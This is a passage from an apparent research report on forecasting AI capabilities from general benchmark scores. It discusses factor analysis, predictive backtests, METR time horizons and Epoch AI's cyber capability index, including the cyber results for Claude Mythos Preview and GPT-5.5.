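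Maimon and colleagues found eight factors using the Kaiser rule, which keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, the variance of a single benchmark. But chance alone pushes some eigenvalues above 1, so the rule would keep several components even if the scores of 96 models on 12 benchmarks were random and had no underlying factors.

The rule of keeping only components with eigenvalues above 1 can be too strict when there are few benchmarks. The first component in Krakauer's analysis of five benchmarks explained 90% of the variance, so its eigenvalue was about 4.5. The other four eigenvalues summed to about 0.5, so none could have reached 1.

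Parallel analysis tests whether a component is larger than chance alone would produce. The analyst generates many random tables with the same number of models and benchmarks as the real one, and records their eigenvalues. The analyst keeps a component only if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues of the same rank. Zhu's largest eigenvalue was 9.53, above its threshold of 1.79, and the second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, leaving one factor.

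These thresholds depend on the number of models. With thousands of models, random eigenvalues stay close to 1, so a much weaker factor can exceed the threshold. In Kearns's data, which covered 4,395 models and 19 tasks, parallel analysis kept five factors even though one dominated. A study that finds only one factor may therefore have had too few models to detect the others.

A large first factor also makes it harder for any other factor to pass. The 12 eigenvalues in Zhu's table must add up to 12, and the first left 2.47 for the other eleven. To pass, the second would have needed to reach 1.57, nearly two-thirds of that remainder. Random tables have no dominant component, so they have far more variance left for the second. A fairer test would compare the real table with simulated ones that contain a single general factor.

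### Structures specified in advance

In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers specify which abilities affect which test questions, calculate the correlations this structure implies, and compare them with the observed ones. The structure can fail this comparison, whereas PCA always produces a first component.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, applied the method to individual answers from more than 4,000 models on version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Its six benchmarks cover general knowledge, graduate-level science, mathematics, instruction following and two kinds of reasoning. Fitting all of the more than 20,000 questions at once was impractical, so the researchers repeated the analysis 400 times with small random samples of questions. They compared six structures:

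| Structure | Assumption | CFI | SRMR | RMSEA | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate factors | One ability per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| One factor | A single ability behind every answer | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| Hierarchical | A general ability that works only through the benchmark abilities | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Correlated factors | One ability per benchmark, free to correlate | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
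| Bifactor | A general ability plus an unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| Correlated bifactor | As above, but the benchmark abilities can correlate | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.58 |

The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better a structure fits than one with no correlations, and 1 is a perfect fit. SRMR is the typical gap between the observed correlations and those the structure implies, and RMSEA measures misfit adjusted for the structure's complexity, so lower is better for both. The AUC measures how well the structure predicts withheld answers, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. All figures are medians.

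A model with separate, unrelated factors fits the correlations worst, which is strong evidence that the abilities are related. A single factor fits much better, and adding an ability for each benchmark improves the fit again. Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor structure, which balances fit, prediction and simplicity. It closely resembles the split between a general score and a domain residual, G + r.

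The correlated bifactor structure fits the correlations best but predicted withheld answers poorly. The researchers treat it as a check on how much flexibility alone can improve the fit. Overfitting may not explain the poor predictions, because the correlated-factors structure also predicted poorly, and it differs from separate factors only in allowing 15 correlations between abilities. With thousands of models, 15 extra numbers shouldn't cut the AUC from 0.90 to 0.55, so the researchers' method of estimating each model's abilities may have worked badly for these structures.

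The AUC can't show how useful the general factor is for forecasting either. The structure with separate factors scored 0.90, almost as high as the bifactor structure, even though it includes no links between benchmarks. A model's answers to some mathematics questions predict its answers to others well, so a structure can score well without a general factor.

None of the structures met the conventional standards for CFI (at least 0.95) and SRMR (at most 0.08). Hardy and colleagues argue that fixed cutoffs suit much smaller data sets, and that with thousands of models a trivial error can look like a serious misfit.

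They also inspected the residuals, which can show where a structure fails. For each pair of questions, they calculated how much the fit would improve if the two could be related for reasons other than the factors. Some pairs needed this extra relation under all six structures, and all six underestimated how strongly questions on different benchmarks were related. The extra relation could come from a shared skill or from something incidental, such as the answer format, and the statistic doesn't distinguish between them.

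The researchers then shuffled the questions between benchmarks and refitted the structures. The flexible ones still fit well, so part of their advantage did not come from what the benchmarks measure.

For one pair of benchmarks, the instruction-following test and MuSR (a test of multi-step informal reasoning), the structures implied a stronger relation than the data showed. Models that used a chat template, a sign of instruction training, had more of the ability specific to the instruction-following test and less of the ability specific to MuSR. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that developers can raise one ability while another falls behind.

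In studies of people, bifactor models tend to exaggerate the general factor because they attribute similarities between questions to it. According to Hardy and colleagues, nobody has checked whether this also happens with language models. The details of the analysis matter most for the leading models. After the researchers adjusted for model size, training practices and who submitted each model, their general factor still ranked models much as the leaderboard did (rank correlation 0.86), but only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

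### Predicting unseen tasks

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, judged methods by how well they predicted a model's scores on tasks it had not yet attempted. In their data set, WILD, 65 models each answered all 109,564 questions across 163 tasks. One factor explains almost 70% of the variance, but parallel analysis allows up to three factors. They therefore estimated three abilities for each model, one of them general.

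The researchers fitted this version to 55 models and tested it on the other ten, using 20 random splits. Each test model answered questions that the method chose one at a time to be as informative as possible. The researchers used those answers to predict the model's scores on 112 other tasks. The average error was under 7 percentage points after 16 questions and under 6 after 128.

After 16 questions, a version with only one ability did about as well as the version with three. It predicted reading comprehension better and competition mathematics worse. After 128 questions, the version with three abilities had a smaller error on every task. Extra factors therefore help only when there is enough evidence to estimate a new model's level on each one, and there may not be enough for a model that has just come out.

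Because the splits were random, some models used for fitting could be newer than the models being predicted. The results therefore do not show how well the method would forecast future models. The main analysis also left out reasoning models, and most of the tasks were short.

### One table, two answers

Zhu ran structural and predictive tests on the same data, taken from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026. The table had 421 configurations, and one model can appear several times with different reasoning settings. The main tests used the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Zhu set the hypotheses and thresholds about an hour before collecting the data, but published the plan only afterwards.

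Four of the benchmarks, which Zhu calls economic, imitate paid work. GDPval compares models' work on professional tasks, τ³-Banking covers banking procedures, Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests command-line work, and τ²-Bench tests tool use.

The structural tests found no separate economic ability. Parallel analysis kept one factor before and after date adjustment. The scree plot and the Kaiser rule also gave one factor. The Bayesian information criterion, which balances fit against the number of parameters, selected four.

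Zhu extracted three factors to measure how dominant the first was, because a single factor accounts for all of the common variance by definition. Release date explained about half of the variation in the first factor, and adjusting for date reduced that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%.

Zhu had predicted a fall of at least 15 points, so the prediction narrowly failed. The miss means little because the 95% interval ran from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, and Zhu had based the 15-point threshold on a misreading of Kearns.

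In the three-factor model, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same factor after date adjustment, with loadings from 0.50 for τ²-Bench to 1.01 for Terminal-Bench 2.1. A harder version of Terminal-Bench (0.82) and a knowledge test that penalises wrong answers (0.69) also loaded on it, so this factor, if real, covers more than economic work.

For the predictive test, Zhu withheld one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Zhu estimated the factors using only the models in the fitting set, so the scores of the models being predicted could not influence the factors.

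| Basis for the prediction | Typical error, in standard deviations | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Release timing and scale | 0.741 | 46% |
| Average of the other benchmarks | 0.474 | 77% |
| Three factors | 0.433 | 81% |

Using three factors instead of the average of the other benchmarks reduced the mean squared error by 0.037, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055. The gain is statistically clear but small. On a benchmark where scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the typical error would fall from 7.1 points to 6.5. The average also predicted scores much better than release timing and scale did, so even a simple general score adds information beyond a model's release date.

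The gains were positive for all four economic benchmarks, although the interval for τ²-Bench included zero. The other eight benchmarks gained slightly more, 0.048 on average, so the extra factors are useful for more than economic work.

The result depends on the prediction method, which Zhu had not fixed in advance. The 0.037 comes from ridge regression, a linear method that keeps the weights small, and another linear method gave 0.036. Two methods based on decision trees did worse with three factors than with the average alone, by 0.23 and 0.18, so someone who had chosen either one would have concluded that one score predicts better. The linear result is more credible because the tree-based methods were less accurate than ridge regression even with only the average, and 96 models may have been too few for them to learn from three inputs.

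### How the tests can disagree

Structural and predictive tests can disagree even when both are correct. In a hypothetical table of eight general benchmarks and four cyber benchmarks, those of the same kind correlate at 0.85 and those of different kinds at 0.70. General ability and cyber ability then correlate at 0.70/0.85, or 0.82, so about a third of the variance in cyber ability is independent of general ability.

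The two largest eigenvalues of this table are 9.56 and 0.94, almost the same as Zhu's. With Zhu's thresholds, parallel analysis would keep one factor. Yet anyone predicting one of the cyber tests would do much better by treating the two abilities separately:

| Basis for the prediction | Typical error, in standard deviations | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the other 11 tests | 0.56 | 68% |
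| General average and cyber average, weighted separately | 0.44 | 81% |
| The eight general tests only | 0.66 | 56% |

Parallel analysis measures how much of the variance in the whole table of scores a second ability explains. The part of cyber ability that is independent of general capability accounts for a small share of that variance, but a much larger share of the variance in a cyber test.

Separate weighting works here because the other three cyber tests measure how good a model is at cyber tasks. Without them, the general tests explain only 56% of the variance, and extracting more factors from the general tests would not help.

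Zhu's predictive test left related benchmarks in the table. When Zhu withheld Terminal-Bench 2.1, for example, its harder version was still among the predictors. The result therefore shows that several factors predict withheld scores better than one factor does when the table includes related tests, but not how well general benchmarks predict a domain with no other results. Zhu recognises that withholding all the economic benchmarks at once would be a sharper test, but did not run it.

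### Faults in the data

Near-duplicate entries make a sample look larger than it is. Many models on the Open LLM Leaderboard are variants of a few base models, so one family's strength can appear hundreds of times and look like a general pattern. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, 89 models remained. The first factor's share rose from 74.5% to 90.2%, and the fall after adjusting for date grew from 14.9 to 24.1 points. The predictive gain was almost unchanged at 0.038.

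Three of the economic benchmarks had scores for only 112 to 121 of the 548 configurations originally on the leaderboard. Zhu's complete grid therefore covers only models that someone chose to run on these newer tests, and its results may not apply to others.

Scores near the bottom or top of a benchmark can create a false factor. On CritPt, a test of research-level physics, most scores were close to zero and a few were much higher. When Zhu extracted three factors, CritPt loaded on one of them at 0.99. That factor could reflect ability in physics, or it could just separate out the few models strong enough to solve any of the problems. Converting scores to log-odds, which spreads out those near 0% and 100%, raised the first factor's share to 91.8%. New tests of dangerous capabilities often start near zero too, so a factor found in them may reflect only their difficulty.

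Averaging benchmarks before the analysis also makes one factor look stronger. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single creativity factor explains 81.5% of the variance across 83 models. That analysis used six domain averages of 67 data sets, and averaging cancels much of what is specific to each data set. Suppose that 66 data sets, eleven in each of six domains, all correlate with one another at 0.5. The first component would explain 51% of the variance among the data sets but 93% among their six domain averages.

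The most serious fault for forecasting is that neither Zhu's 12 benchmarks nor the six that Hardy and colleagues used include a test of dangerous capabilities. Adding a single cyber benchmark would not be enough to test whether one factor also fits cyber scores. Suppose that eleven general benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.8 and with the cyber benchmark at 0.5. The general benchmarks would explain only 31% of the variance in the cyber scores, but the second eigenvalue would be just 0.67. Even if the cyber scores had no correlation with the others, it would only reach 1. The Kaiser rule and parallel analysis would report one factor in either case.

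### A protocol for a dangerous domain

Zhu recommends that anyone introducing a benchmark run both kinds of test. The benchmark measures something new if it forms its own factor after date adjustment and several factors predict its results better than a single score does. If it passes only the predictive test, it shares with existing benchmarks some structure that a single score misses. If it passes neither, it mostly measures general progress again.

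Forecasting a dangerous capability calls for a stricter version, which tests predictions for later models:

1. Choose a past date, and use only models released before it and results available at the time. Keep one configuration of each model, and fix the prediction method and the measure of error in advance.
2. Calculate the general score without any benchmark from the dangerous domain. For cyber, this means leaving out security questions as well as exploit tests. Repeat the calculation without programming and command-line benchmarks to see how much the forecast depends on closely related skills.
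3. Fit a curve that predicts the domain results from the general score. Then remove the date trend from both and check whether models with unusually high general scores for their release date also do unusually well in the domain.
4. Predict the domain results of models released after the chosen date, once from their actual general scores and once from general scores forecast by extending the earlier trend.
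5. Make a competing forecast by extending the trend in the domain's own results up to the same date, and compare the errors.

Step 4 distinguishes two sources of error. If predictions from the actual general scores are accurate but predictions from the forecast scores are not, the general trend changed but the relationship between general scores and domain scores did not. If both sets of predictions are poor, that relationship may have changed.

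If the general score predicts later models well but fails the date-adjusted check in step 3, it is useful for forecasting the trend but not for ranking models released around the same time. If the domain trend predicts better than the general score at several starting dates, the forecaster should rely mainly on domain tests, even if parallel analysis finds only one factor.

The comparison should also report how often, and by how much, each method's forecasts were too low, because underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates.

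This protocol needs many more domain results than most developers or governments have published. Zhu's gain of 0.037 was clear with 96 configurations. With ten later models and equally variable errors, the interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.09, too wide to show which method was better. Repeating the test from several starting dates would help, but less than adding the same number of independent forecasts, because many of the repeated forecasts would cover the same models.

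## How accurate forecasts from a general score have been

Few forecasters have predicted a capability from a general score and then checked the result. The most thorough attempt, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), compared six methods on past data and used one to predict scores for January 2026.

### Six methods on 38 models

Two of the six methods fit an S-shaped curve that predicts a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or training compute. The other four first fit a straight line that predicts a general measure of capability from date or compute, then an S-shaped curve that predicts the benchmark score from that measure. Pimpale and colleagues tried two general measures: the first principal component of benchmark scores, as in observational scaling laws, and the Elo rating based on visitors' votes on Chatbot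 Arena.

The researchers wanted to predict the best score available at a given time, so they fitted the straight lines and the one-step curves only to models that had set a new record. They fitted the second-step curve to all the models, so a two-step method has more data on how benchmark scores change with capability.

The backtest used 38 models from version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, sorted by release date into four groups. Each method was fitted to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error on record-setting models across six benchmarks, in percentage points.

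| General measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None (one step) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Using the first component as an intermediate step cut the error of the date-based forecast by about a third. An intermediate step did not always help, since forecasting from compute through Elo was the least accurate method.

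Pimpale and colleagues also tested how well each measure predicts a benchmark score when the forecaster already knows the new model's value on that measure. The typical error across all models was 6.8 points for the first component, 8.0 for Elo, 10.2 for compute and 14.6 for release date. They calculated the component from the other five benchmarks, leaving out the one being predicted. Zhu also left out only one benchmark at a time, so neither test shows how accurate the predictions are when a whole domain is missing from the general score.

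The 8.2-point error applies only to short-range forecasts. Some of the test periods lasted just two months, and each contained few record-setting models.

### The forecasts for January 2026

For the real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo ratings from release dates, because nearly every leading model had a rating. They chose three tests of agents: SWE-bench Verified for programming, Cybench for cybersecurity and RE-Bench for machine-learning research. They ran 17 models on the first two with a simple agent that could use a command line, run Python and edit files. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave them RE-Bench results for eight models.

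The "low-elicitation" forecast used only results from simple agents. The "high-elicitation" forecast added the best results on public leaderboards, where teams had built better tools or let the model make more attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple agent and 62.2% with the best public agent.

| Benchmark | Low elicitation, January 2026 | High elicitation, January 2026 | Later milestone, with 95% interval |
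|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.0 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The milestones assume high elicitation on every benchmark except RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches human experts. With low elicitation, models would not reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified until January 2028.

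The 87% forecast was about six points too high. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) collects the scores that developers published for their own models. The best by January 2026 was 80.9%, from Claude Opus 4.5, and Claude Opus 4.6 got 80.8% in February. Anthropic then reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, so a model passed 90% very close to the predicted date. Only a test with an equally simple agent could confirm or refute the 54% forecast.

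Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they did not account for reasoning models. The January error was instead an overestimate, which faults in the benchmark may partly explain. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of those, about 82 tasks or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved every task correctly could therefore have scored as low as 84%. Mythos must have passed at least 50 of the flawed tasks to reach 93.9%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so the highest scores may partly reflect memorization.

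The Cybench and RE-Bench forecasts are more relevant to dangerous capabilities, but they have not been checked against results. Checking the Cybench forecast fairly requires a result from early 2026 with a known agent and a known number of attempts per task. METR has merged RE-Bench into a larger set of tasks and publishes a combined result for each model, which can't be compared with the RE-Bench forecast of 0.73.

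### From general score to task length

METR expresses that combined result as a time horizon. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to how long the task takes people. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time at tasks that take people two hours.

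When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of this horizon. Ho and colleagues published a formula for the link, using their own capability scale:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

Doubling the time horizon therefore takes ln 2/3.69, or 0.19 units, which is about 4.5 ECI points. The two models that anchor the ECI give a similar figure. On the newer version of METR's tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a horizon of 11.4 minutes and GPT-5 has a horizon of 203 minutes. That is 4.2 doublings over 20 ECI points, or 4.8 points per doubling.

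Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to a random 60% of the models METR had measured, and it accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon among the rest. The median for single benchmarks was 62%, across the 18 with enough data. SWE-bench Verified predicted horizons less accurately than assigning every model the average horizon would have. FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, reached 97%, but Ho and colleagues point out that it shared only about ten models with METR's data, and a high figure is much easier to get with so few.

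Because the split was random, the formula mostly had to fill gaps in a trend whose later part was already visible.

### Predictions of new models' horizons

Mordi reports in *Epoch data shows Gemini 3 Pro leads with 4.9-hour time horizon* that Epoch AI used the link between the general score and time horizon to make predictions for three new models at the end of 2025. Among models already measured, the general score accounted for 92% of the variation in time horizon. The predictions look less impressive when compared with METR's figures for the newer set of tasks, which Donahue lists.

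| Model | Predicted horizon | METR's estimate | METR's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.9 hours | 3.7 hours | 2.3 to 6.5 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 hours | 5.9 hours | 3.2 to 14.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.6 hours | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.7 hours |

Of the three models, the one with the longest predicted time horizon had the shortest measured one. The other two predictions were too low by 40% and 47%. However, METR's intervals are so wide that two of the predictions fall inside them and the third is only just outside. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.5 was even less certain, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, according to the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*.

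Testing these forecasts with revised scores would make them look more accurate than they were. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* now gives GPT-5.2 an ECI of 155, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 153 and Opus 4.5 at 152. A backtest with today's scores would correctly identify the leading model, but Epoch AI's prediction at the time put Gemini first.

In 2026, forecasters made very different predictions for Claude Mythos Preview. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* used Anthropic's version of the ECI, which adds results from the company's internal benchmarks. Anthropic published the scores only as a plot, so the forecaster read the values off it and related them to METR's horizons. The fit accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the logarithm of the 50% horizon, and it predicted 40.3 hours for Mythos and 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7.

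Donahue used developers' published scores instead and predicted about 16 hours for Mythos. His preferred line, fitted to 14 recent models, accounted for 97.7% of the variation. Other curves, fitted to a longer series of 19 models, gave predictions from 7.7 to 27.1 hours, although all but one accounted for at least 94% of the variation. The curves nearly agreed over the range of past models but diverged beyond it.

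In May, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos, which is compatible with both 16.4 and 40.3 hours. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Its tracker still listed Opus 4.7 among the models without a horizon.

To estimate a 50% horizon, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails about half the time. The set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the longest took 30 hours, which is less than the 40.3-hour prediction. The 80% horizons would allow a better comparison, because both predictions (5.5 hours from Anthropic's index and 2.7 hours from Donahue's line) are well within the range of the tasks.

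In November 2026, METR released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure.

### Why a near-perfect fit is weak evidence

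A shared time trend can produce a near-perfect fit on its own. Among Donahue's 14 models, his index accounts for 97.7% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, but release date alone accounts for 94%, without any benchmark scores.

The index provides information about horizons beyond what release date provides. Models that scored higher on the index than expected for their release date also tended to have longer horizons than expected for that date. The correlation between these two deviations is 0.79, with a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 0.9.

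Donahue's table also allows a comparison with the horizon's own past trend. Suppose that a forecaster in September 2025 fitted straight lines to the eight models released over the previous year, and used them to predict the six released from November 2025 to February 2026. The typical errors would have been:

| Basis for the prediction | Error in doublings of the horizon | Error in time |
|---|---|---|
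| Each new model's actual index score | 0.29 | 1 month |
| Index scores forecast from their past trend | 0.43 | 1.5 months |
| Past trend in horizons, without the index | 0.43 | 1.5 months |

All three methods did well over these few months, but the index helped only once the new models were out and had benchmark scores. Forecasting the index and then converting the forecast into a horizon gave almost the same answers as extending the horizon trend directly, because the index and the horizon had both been rising in nearly straight lines.

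Six models are too few to establish the size of the advantage. The comparison also favours the index, since Donahue estimated all the scores together in 2026, with data that nobody had in September 2025. His index draws on several programming benchmarks, and METR's tasks also test programming, so this is an easier case than predicting performance in biology from general scores.

A time horizon is close to a general score. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) estimates one ability for each model from its results on METR's tasks. Once rescaled, those abilities account for 99.6% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. An accurate prediction of the horizon therefore shows mainly that two broad measures agree. Separate time horizons for cyber tasks are useful because predicting the overall horizon would not reveal a model that was unusually good at the cyber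 tasks and average at the rest.

A forecast that is accurate on METR's tasks may not be accurate on ordinary work. The older tasks were self-contained and had answers that a program could check, and METR found that models did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons extrapolated from the ECI greatly overstate the length of the research tasks that models complete inside OpenAI, and that the gap grew between June and October 2026.

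Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, looked at whether the public record can support such forecasts. Only seven of the 62 models he collected data on had both a training-compute estimate and a METR time horizon, and 52 of the 71 quantitative results came from METR's time-horizon programme. Those results share tasks and methods, so a fault in the tasks could bias all of them in the same direction.

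### Turning errors into months of notice

Dividing an error in a general score by the pace of progress converts it into time. At 15 points a year, an error of 5 points equals four months of progress. A doubling of the time horizon also corresponds to roughly 5 points, so a time-horizon forecast that is wrong by a factor of two is about four months early or late. By this measure, Epoch AI's three predictions at the end of 2025 were off by one and a half to four months.

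The number of months that an error in a benchmark score corresponds to depends on the score's position on the curve. With a slope of 0.1, the 8.2-point error from the backtest of 38 models corresponds to less than three months if the benchmark is at 50%, but more than five months if the forecast is 90% and the true score is 82%.

These conversions assume the pace is right. If the true pace is 20 points a year instead of 15, the forecast is 5 points too low after one year and 10 after two.

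METR found that Anthropic's internal index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026). A forecast that extended the old trend for a year would have ended 11 months behind, or 6 to 22 months behind across that interval. METR's figure includes unreleased models, and an earlier estimate without them was 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the improvement. Epoch AI, which tracks released models from all companies, still finds a steady 14 points a year.

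The number of ECI points that corresponds to each doubling of METR's horizon can change too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that growth in the ECI accelerated by 90% in April 2024, while growth in METR's horizon accelerated by only 40%, in October of that year. If both estimates are right, a doubling that corresponded to 5 ECI points before April would correspond to 6.8 after October. A forecaster who kept using 5 points would expect horizons to grow about a third faster than they did.

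Changes in the test add further error. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks and is 3 hours 23 minutes on the newer ones. The model is the same, but the difference is equal to more than two months of progress. Costa compared seven models measured on both versions and found that each doubling of the horizon on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (interval 1.02 to 1.39). A forecaster who joined the two series without adjustment could mistake the change of test for faster progress.

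Saturation makes the results more sensitive to such choices. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the newer set of tasks as already nearly saturated. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). At four months per doubling, a 20% fall equals about 1.3 months of progress, which is less than the typical error of the horizon trend in the comparison above.

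Elicitation can matter more than any of this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33% and 62.2% on SWE-bench Verified, depending on how it was elicited. With a slope of 0.1, that difference equals 12 points on the general score, or nearly ten months of progress. If a developer relies on a forecast fitted to simple agents, an outside team with better tools could reach the threshold most of a year earlier than predicted.

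### Average accuracy and accuracy at a threshold

A forecasting method can have a small average error and still fail for the model that matters most. Using the new models' actual index scores, the forecaster in the September 2025 example would have predicted horizons that were too long for five of the six models. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable of the six, which had a predicted horizon of 9.8 hours and a measured horizon of 12 hours. A company that planned to tighten its safeguards at ten hours and relied on this forecast would have expected none of the six models to reach that point.

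Donahue's own line also underestimated Opus 4.6, by about 25%. He suggests that Anthropic may have trained it specifically for long autonomous work. The gap could also be random error, since METR's interval for the model runs from 5 to 66 hours. An interval that wide leaves some doubt about whether the model crossed ten hours.

Forecasting too late a date for a dangerous capability is more dangerous than forecasting one that is too early, and a method that is right on average gives a date that is too late about half the time.

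The larger the typical forecast error, the earlier a developer should act. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, a developer that wants to be ready in 95% of cases has to finish preparing 8.2 points before the predicted crossing. At 15 points a year, that is six and a half months. If the safeguards take another six months to build, the developer must decide more than a year ahead, and any error in the estimated annual pace grows over that time.

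## Cyber capability against the general trend

Cyber is the dangerous domain with the most public data on how models have improved over time. Epoch AI publishes a cyber version of its general capability index, and several groups have measured the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete. Cyber capability seems to have improved at roughly the same pace as general capability until early 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better on cyber tests than past trends implied. It matters to forecasters whether these models improved unusually fast at cyber in particular or at nearly everything.

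### How Epoch AI built the Cyber ECI

The general index contains almost no cyber benchmarks, so Epoch AI first fits the general benchmarks together with 34 cyber benchmarks, using its older least-squares method. This puts the cyber benchmarks on the general scale, because some models have taken both kinds of test. Epoch AI then re-estimates each model's capability from its cyber scores alone, as it does for its mathematics index.

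Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counts about fifteen cyber benchmarks, apparently because it counts families of tests. Two of the families come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), one with four difficulty levels of short tasks and the other with two simulated networks. Counting each level and network separately, along with two versions of an OpenAI test and OpenAI's 15 private simulated networks, gives exactly 34. If Epoch AI counted this way, nearly half of the benchmarks are OpenAI's private networks, which would help to compare OpenAI's models with one another but not with Mythos Preview.

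Most of the tests measure whether a model can exploit a known flaw, and only one focuses on defence. Some benchmarks include impossible tasks, so Epoch AI adjusts their scores. For example, ExploitGym estimates that only 60 to 70% of its 898 flaws allow the exploit that the test requires. Epoch AI therefore treats 65% as a perfect score, which turns a raw score of 52% into 80%. It found that the results were not sensitive to the chosen maximum as long as it was at least 50%.

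The Cyber ECI, like the mathematics index, can reveal a sudden jump but not a lasting difference in pace, because the joint fit scales cyber progress to the general pace. Stating a jump in months avoids part of this problem. Doubling the width of the cyber scale would double both a model's lead and the yearly rate of progress, so the lead in months would stay the same.

### Two models above the cyber trend

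The Cyber ECI had followed a straight line since early 2025. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5. The line rises 14 points a year, so these leads equal roughly 8 and 3.5 points.

GPT-5.5 was level with the general trend or slightly behind it. In a table published in May 2026, Epoch AI gave it a general score of 158.2, with an interval of 155.4 to 165.8. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and adding 14 points a year gives about 160 for GPT-5.5's release date. That puts GPT-5.5 about six weeks behind the trend, though the interval is wide enough that it could have been level. A forecast of its cyber capability from its general score would probably have been a few points too low.

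The general trend starts in September 2024 with the first reasoning models, while the cyber trend starts a few months later and depends on fewer benchmarks. Starting the general trend from Epoch AI's score for o1-mini or o1, two of OpenAI's earliest reasoning models, would put it at 159 or 161.5 instead of 160. GPT-5.5 is one to three points below the line in every case.

Mythos Preview is harder to compare with the general trend. Epoch AI has no general score for an early version of the model, and the best general evidence for the version released in April comes from Anthropic. The model scored 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, compared with 65.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. With a slope of 0.1, that gain equals about 9 points on the general scale, while the general trend rose by little more than 2 over the same period. If the model's other abilities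 had improved as much, it would have been roughly five months ahead of the general trend as well, and its cyber residual would have been small. But command-line work is similar to cyber work, so the score is weak evidence of how much the model improved in other areas, such as medicine.

The difference between the early and April versions also explains some of the public disagreement about whether Mythos Preview was special. According to Epoch AI, the early version was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber capability, and the April version was much better at developing exploits. Some published comparisons used the early version. Others used benchmarks on which Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored near the maximum, which hid the difference.

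### Anthropic's account of where the skills came from

According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for these cyber skills and attributed them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The model's system card, Anthropic (2026), describes a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks, as one would expect if a single cause had improved many skills at once.

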